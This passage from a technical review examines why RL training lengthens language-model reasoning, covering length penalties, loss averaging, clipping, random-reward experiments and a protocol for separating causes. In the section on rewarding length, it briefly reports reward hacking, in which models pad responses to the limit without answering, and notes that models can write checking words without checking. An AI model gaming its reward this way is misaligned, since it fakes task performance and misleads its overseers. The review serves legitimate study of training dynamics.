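However, there is no way to be certain during the response that the answer won't change. When Lorup instead stopped the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 points on the hard problems and 2.4 points on the broader set. Reasoning that usually changes nothing can still raise the expected reward, and a reward for correctness alone does not penalize extra tokens. But this rule also stops the model at points where it would not have stopped on its own, so the drop in accuracy overstates the value of a final round of checking.

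### Training the same model to write different amounts

These experiments test a finished model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota studied how length relates to accuracy across training runs. They trained many policies, keeping most settings the same but varying how they controlled length. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained all three on DAPO-Math-17k with 16 responses per prompt, a 16K-token limit and no KL penalty.

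Two of the training methods had no length penalty and used sequence averaging or token averaging. The others were:

- RLOO-LP: Arora and Zanette's length penalty for correct answers.
- DRPO: a loss that gives shorter correct answers more weight.
- ALP: a length penalty that is stronger on problems the model solves more often.

ALP's reward is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ is correct}\}-\beta\,|y|\,\max\!\big(\mathrm{acc}(x),\,1/G\big)$$

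where $\mathrm{acc}(x)$ is the fraction of responses to the prompt that are correct, $G$ is the group size and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the length penalty. With $\beta=0.0001$, a 4,000-token response loses 0.2 if the model solves the problem half the time, but only 0.025 if it solves it once in 16 attempts. The researchers tried all five methods on the distilled model and only token averaging and ALP on the other two.

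In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, then leveled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. Its best policy trained with ALP scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the policy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The distilled model did best at intermediate lengths on all four mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy also peaked and then fell on programming tasks. Raising the test limit from 32K to 64K tokens didn't change its pattern in mathematics, so truncated answers can't explain the decline.

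One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which did about as well without a penalty as with the best one. Another was AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, where accuracy kept rising with response length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. In the LUSPO experiments, longer responses also came with higher accuracy. The best length therefore depends on the problems, and for hard enough problems it may be longer than any length tested.

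Where accuracy did fall, the researchers measured how often the model's most frequent answer to a problem was correct. This share kept rising with length, but individual responses matched the most frequent answer less often. For example, suppose a policy with short responses solves each of 5 problems out of 10 in 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its most frequent answer is correct on 50% of problems, and its average accuracy is 45%. If a policy with longer responses solves 7 of the 10, but each in only 60% of attempts, these figures become 70% and 42%.

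The longer policy would be better for majority voting, in which a user samples several answers and takes the most common one. But the RL reward scores each response separately, so it would favor the shorter policy. If training without a penalty moved a model from the shorter policy to the longer one, the exact gradient could not explain the change. The benchmark results don't show that this happened, because the reward depends on accuracy on the training problems, and that accuracy might have kept rising with length.

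The gap in length between correct and wrong answers also depended on the loss. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the gap was wide under both sequence averaging and DRPO, which average over the tokens of each response. The researchers attribute this to the losses penalizing long wrong answers too weakly. Training with these losses was unstable for this model, whose responses to the same prompt varied widely in length. It was stable for the distilled model, whose response lengths varied less than half as much relative to their average.

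Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B, without RL, to write less. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers per problem, and Lorup fine-tuned it mainly on the two shortest correct ones. On 8,983 new problems with a limit of 32K reasoning tokens, the resulting Concise-9B used 34% fewer tokens than the original and was about as accurate (82.0% versus 82.2%). On the hard and broader sets, 86% of the reasoning it eliminated had come after the original model's answer stopped changing.

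Concise-9B's shorter responses did reduce accuracy on long problems. When Lorup let the truncated responses continue to 80K tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original model, and 15 of the 25 were competition problems. The 95% interval is wide, from 1 to 49 problems. Much of the original model's length was therefore unnecessary, but some of its longest reasoning did lead to correct answers.

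### Rewarding length itself

Chen and colleagues tested whether a reward for length would improve accuracy, as it might if longer reasoning caused better answers. They added a response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Responses grew, but they were less accurate and fewer finished within the limit, which Chen and colleagues call reward hacking. On a problem that the model always fails, rewards differ only by length, so a response that runs to the limit without answering earns the most.

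They also tried to encourage length without rewarding it, by training only on problems whose correct responses were longer than the wrong ones. Again, responses grew longer and accuracy fell. One likely reason is that even if length has no effect on success, the correct responses to many problems will be longer by chance, and training on only those problems teaches the model to write more. This growth is optimizer-driven because the method selects the samples and leaves the reward unchanged.

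Rewarding words such as "wait," "verify" and "alternatively," up to 20 per response, also lengthened responses but did not noticeably hurt accuracy. That fits Wang and Reid's finding that checking matters more than length, although a model can write these words without checking anything.

He et al. trained Qwen3 models with a similar length reward. Responses grew, but as they grew later in training, they also repeated the same steps more often. Under a length penalty, Qwen3-4B's responses first became shorter while accuracy held up, then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer.

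For each question, their own method compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of the sampled responses, then rewards length if the longer half did better and penalizes it if the shorter half did. Accuracy on a 2026 competition benchmark was up to 4 points higher than with plain GRPO, and Qwen3-4B's responses averaged up to 37% fewer tokens than before training. With a small group of responses, though, one half will often do better by chance, so the method sometimes rewards length when it should penalize it, or the reverse.

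## How can an experiment tell the causes apart?

The reward and the optimizer both act on every update, so a single training run can't show which one made responses longer. Experimenters change one and keep the other fixed, use a reward that carries no information, or look more closely at the responses and gradients of an ordinary run.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
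| Change the reward, keep the loss | Whether the reward affects length under that loss | How much the loss amplified the effect |
| Change the loss, keep the reward | Whether the loss affects length under that reward | The cause of any remaining growth |
| Constant reward | Whether length changes when all responses score the same | Biases that act only when scores differ |
| Random reward | Effects of clipping and chance | Effects of loss averaging |
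| Length-balanced reward | Whether growth depends on a link between score and length | Growth from content that takes more words |
| Compare rewards at equal length | How much reward rose apart from length | What made responses longer |
| Track correct and wrong answers separately | Which answers grew | Why they grew |
| Split one batch's gradient | Which way each part of the update first pushes length | What happens over a whole run |

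### Changing the reward or the loss

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* compares three reward configurations. With plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing. With an added reward for good reasoning steps but no length penalty, they grew without limit. With both the added reward and the penalty, their length stayed stable. The reward can therefore determine whether responses grow or shrink, but these runs don't show how much the responses would have grown under another loss.

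Changing the loss has a similar limit. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, for example, can't show whether the reward caused the growth that remained under Dr. GRPO.

Some methods make it hard to separate the reward from the loss. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer, and gives tokens before the mistake a higher advantage than those after it. A setting $\lambda$ controls how much positive credit the correct part earns, and Han and colleagues set it to zero to avoid what they call length hacking. Growth from a larger $\lambda$ is reward-driven if the reward is defined to include the second model's judgment, but optimizer-driven if the reward is only the check of the final answer. An experimenter therefore needs to define the reward before the run.

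### Rewards that carry no information

When every response gets the same reward, all of GRPO's advantages are zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave every response a reward of 0, and the model's accuracy didn't change. If response length changes in such a run, the cause must be something like the KL penalty or a numerical fault. With PPO, as in the run where every answer failed, an inaccurate value network could also be the cause.

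A random reward, such as a coin flip for each response, does produce nonzero advantages, but they are unrelated to the responses. Shao and colleagues show that the expected gradient is zero without clipping, even if the loss divides by response length:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0$$

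Sequence averaging changes length systematically only if the advantages are related to the responses, and a random reward removes that relation. So even if length stays stable under a random reward, sequence averaging could still cause growth under a real one.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also describes an inverted reward, which gives correct answers 0 and wrong ones 1. This flips the sign of every GRPO advantage. On the first step after sampling, the flip reverses both the reward's effect on length and the effect of dividing by length, so inverting the reward can't separate the two. It can reveal effects that don't reverse, such as those of the KL penalty.

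### Balanced rewards and matched responses

A length-balanced reward still carries information about quality, but longer answers don't score higher on average. The balance has to hold among answers to the same prompt, and it can fail as the policy's outputs change during training. Even if it holds, responses can grow because higher-scoring content may take more words.

Comparing rewards at equal length, as Singhal and colleagues did with 20-token buckets, has a selection problem. After training, a policy may write 100-token answers only to the easiest questions, so its 100-token answers and the starting model's would differ in the questions they answer as well as the policy that wrote them. Matching answers by both prompt and length avoids this but leaves fewer answers to compare.

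Selection also affects the average lengths of correct and wrong answers. If half the wrong answers are 500-token attempts at easy problems and half are 2,000-token attempts at hard ones, learning to solve the easy problems raises the average length of wrong answers from 1,250 tokens to 2,000 without lengthening any attempt.

### Splitting a batch's gradient before training

An experimenter can estimate the first push on length from one batch of responses, without training at all. Imagine adding the same small number $b$ to the end token's score at every step. For response $i$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $b$, at $b=0$, is

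$$S_i=e_i-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}p_{i,t}$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the end token's probability at step $t$, and $e_i$ is 1 if the response ended by itself and 0 if the length limit cut it off. The sum includes the decisions to continue, which a calculation based only on the final end token would miss.

Under GRPO with sequence averaging, the group's total push on $b$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}S_i=\sum_i\frac{A_i}{c}S_i+\sum_iA_i\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}-\frac{1}{c}\right)S_i$$

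A positive total makes the policy stop sooner. The first term on the right is the effect under constant normalization, and the second is the effect that dividing by length adds. Setting $c$ to the average response length gives both rules the same total token weight.

In the earlier worked example, the group had two correct answers of 120 tokens and wrong answers of 50 and 250 tokens, so its average length is 135 tokens. With $c=135$, the first part is +0.0044 and the second is −0.0118, for a total of −0.0073. The reward favors shorter responses here, but the division by length outweighs it. Replacing $A_i$ with $r_i$ minus the group mean would also separate out the effect of the standard deviation across prompts.

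Researchers can score the same saved responses with a second reward to measure how each combination of reward and loss initially pushes the model toward longer or shorter responses. But this method captures only direct changes in the model's tendency to stop. The model may also write more because words like "wait" or "alternatively" become more likely.

A more complete test uses the gradient of average length itself:

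$$\nabla\bar L=\mathbb{E}\big[(|y|-\bar L)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The dot product of the gradient of expected response length with each part of the update predicts how a small step along that part will change length. The gradient and the update must be estimated from separate samples of responses, because otherwise the calculation multiplies each response's gradient by itself, and that product doesn't average to zero. Even with separate samples, the prediction applies only to the current policy and doesn't account for clipping.

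### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher trains the same starting model four times, once with each combination of two rewards and two losses. One reward favors long answers and the other is balanced. One loss uses sequence averaging and the other uses constant normalization. Answers average 400 tokens before training. The table gives invented average lengths after training.

| | Constant normalization | Sequence averaging | Increase from sequence averaging |
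|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced reward | 420 | 480 | 60 |
| Biased reward | 600 | 960 | 360 |
| Increase from biased reward | 180 | 480 | |

A main effect is the average effect of one change across both settings of the other. The main effect of sequence averaging is (60 + 360)/2, or 210 tokens, and the main effect of the biased reward is (180 + 480)/2, or 330 tokens. Sequence averaging adds 360 tokens with the biased reward but only 60 with the balanced one, so the interaction is 360 − 60, or 300 tokens.

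The optimizer's share of the 540-token difference between the shortest and longest results depends on whether we change the loss or the reward first. If we change the loss first, it adds 60 tokens, or 11% of the difference. If we change the reward first, the loss then adds 360 tokens, or 67%. Averaging the two orders gives 39%, but this splits the 300-token interaction equally between the two causes. Those 300 tokens appear only when both changes are present, so we can't assign them to either cause by measurement.

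Without an interaction, the percentage would be well defined. If the last result were 660 tokens instead of 960, sequence averaging would add 60 tokens under either reward, which is 25% of the 240-token difference. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If the last result were 686 tokens, sequence averaging would lengthen answers by 14% under either reward, so there would be no interaction in percentage terms. There would still be one in tokens, because the increases would be 60 and 86.

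The two causes probably interact in real training, because the loss divides advantages that come from the reward. In the toy policy with a single stop logit, for example, the averaging rules differ systematically only when the reward depends on length.

The example's 210 tokens also measure only the averaging rule's effect, not the whole optimizer's. Answers grew by 20 tokens even with the balanced reward and constant normalization. Clipping or the content that the balanced reward favors might have caused that growth.

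No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained all four combinations and reported their lengths. The LUSPO paper (Liu and colleagues) comes close. It crossed two losses with two sets of problems, and both the loss and the problems affected length. But changing the problems also changes how often the model succeeds, which changes the effect of dividing by length, so the comparison doesn't vary the reward separately from the loss.

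*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests both averaging rules and several length penalties. Its runs made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and fewer than 10% of responses exceeded the length limit at the start. These are good conditions for separating the causes, but the five methods it compares don't pair every penalty with both averaging rules.

### What training with random rewards has shown

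The best-known experiments with random rewards measured accuracy rather than length. Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, rewarding each response by coin flip and using no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

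Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 2% has a ceiling of 2.4%, while one with a probability of 85% has a ceiling of 102%, which it can never reach. They argue that this difference favors what the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, and these were more often correct than the others. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

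*Spurious Rewards* tested the effect of clipping by removing it in three ways: turning it off in the code, using larger update batches, and sampling fewer prompts at a time. None of these gave a reliable improvement. But the two changes to batch size also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so those models had less opportunity to change. Turning clipping off in the code kept the number of updates the same, but results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The paper's later conference abstract still presents clipping bias as the explanation.

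Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and reached a different conclusion. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They also trained a distilled Llama model without clipping, and its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before the gradients exploded around step 150.

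They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the unclipped part changes sign from response to response, so its sum over $n$ responses grows only as $\sqrt n$. If the correction always had the same sign, its sum would grow as $n$, and the two sums would be about equal in size after about 300 responses.

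*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, considers the question open. Besides clipping, it discusses two explanations, Chen and colleagues' argument that stronger models tolerate random rewards better and the possibility that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training.

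These experiments offer only indirect evidence about response length. If clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, it could make the model stop more reliably after a finished answer and less often in the middle of one, so responses could become shorter or longer overall. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen's solutions with code were less repetitive, so the shift toward code may have shortened responses. Turning clipping off could lengthen responses by raising entropy, since *NGRPO* reports that response length on evaluation problems tracked entropy. Rerunning the experiment with the same number of updates and recording response lengths would show how clipping affects length.

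Clipping may matter more under a real reward, when the clipped responses are not a random selection. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) describes training with RLOO, a method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Late in training, responses became extremely long, mostly because of filler. The paper suggests that clipping affected long responses more often, which removed much of the penalty on long wrong answers. Random rewards wouldn't reproduce this effect, because they penalize long wrong answers no more than other responses.

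### Making the runs comparable

Changing the averaging rule usually changes the size of the gradient too. Liu and colleagues note in a comment in the Dr. GRPO code that constants other than the token budget also work but give different gradient sizes. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, but not every difference. Many programs cap the size of the gradient before passing it to Adam, and the cap may affect one loss more than the other. If the KL penalty is a separate term, its strength relative to the reward can also change.

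Gradient size can also change as responses grow. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) shows that under certain assumptions, long responses produce larger gradients when each response gets a single reward. Larger gradients can make training less stable, though they don't necessarily encourage length. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) finds that the largest safe step size depends on response length, so a learning rate that works for 400-token responses may be too high once they reach 1,600. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately for each loss, then checking that the policies move away from the starting model at similar rates per token.

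Early changes in length can alter later rewards. Suppose sequence averaging lengthens responses from 400 tokens to 800 in the first 100 steps, and the model can then check its work, which makes long answers more accurate. From then on, the reward also favors length. The final difference in length between runs with the two losses includes this reward-driven growth, even though sequence averaging started it. To separate the two causes, an experimenter can save the policy at step 100 and continue training it with each loss. If responses keep growing under constant normalization, sequence averaging is no longer needed to sustain the growth.

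A length limit can hide growth in response length. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens, and without it half of a policy's responses would take 600 tokens and half would take 3,000. If training raises the share of long responses to 80%, the average without a limit would rise from 1,800 tokens to 2,520, but the recorded average rises only from 800 to 920. The average among responses that finish stays at 600.

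*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* avoids this problem by reporting the share of truncated responses separately from the average length of the finished ones. GRPO and GSPO had many more truncated responses than the paper's own method, but their finished responses were slightly shorter on average. Someone who saw only the finished responses would have thought that GRPO and GSPO made the model more concise.

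Measured response length also depends on which problems are used. According to *NGRPO*, its method and DAPO produced longer responses during training because both discard problems that the model always solves. On a fixed set of evaluation problems, DAPO's responses got steadily shorter. Discarding the solved problems also lowered the average training reward, so neither training length nor training reward is comparable between methods that select problems differently.

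Two runs compared at the same training step can differ in response length just because one learns faster. Suppose one run reaches 60% accuracy after 200 steps and another after 400, both with 900-token responses. At step 200, the slower run might average 650 tokens and seem to limit length growth. Comparing the runs at equal accuracy removes the effect of learning speed, but it can also hide a real effect, because a loss may raise accuracy by making responses longer. Plotting length against both steps and accuracy shows which case applies.

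Finally, single runs can be misleading, as the unclipped runs with random rewards were. Suppose the average length after training varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 60 tokens. The interaction in the two-by-two example combines four averages, so with one run per combination its standard error is 120 tokens. An estimate of 300 tokens would then be compatible with true values from about 65 to 535. Five runs per combination would reduce the standard error to about 54 tokens.

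### A minimal protocol

1. Choose one starting model, one prompt template and a fixed set of evaluation problems that ranges from easy to hard. Set a length limit that few responses reach, and check this throughout training.
2. Sample several responses to each training prompt and score them with both rewards. Confirm that one reward favors length among answers to the same prompt and the other doesn't.
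3. Split the first gradient for all four combinations of reward and loss, and write down the predicted direction of each change in length.
4. Tune the learning rate for each loss in short trial runs. Keep the number of updates per batch, the clipping limits and the selection of problems the same.
5. Train all four combinations with at least five seeds each. Add one run with a constant reward to check for faults, and several with random rewards, with and without clipping.
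6. Save the policies partway through and continue some of them with the other loss or the other reward.
7. Report all four average lengths with their uncertainty, then the main effects and the interaction. Give a percentage for each cause only if the interaction is small.

| What to log | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Length of every response, and the share truncated | Growth hidden by the limit |
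| Length of correct and wrong answers to each evaluation problem | Changes in which problems the model fails |
| Difference in reward between long and short answers to the same prompt | A reward that starts to favor length during training |
| End token's probability at every step | Changes in the tendency to stop |
| Share of tokens clipped, separately for positive and negative advantages | Unequal clipping of good and bad responses |
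| Gradient size before any cap, and learning rate | Losses that train at different speeds |
| KL divergence per token, and entropy | Policies that have moved different distances or become more random |
| Share of responses with repeated text | Growth from filler or loops |
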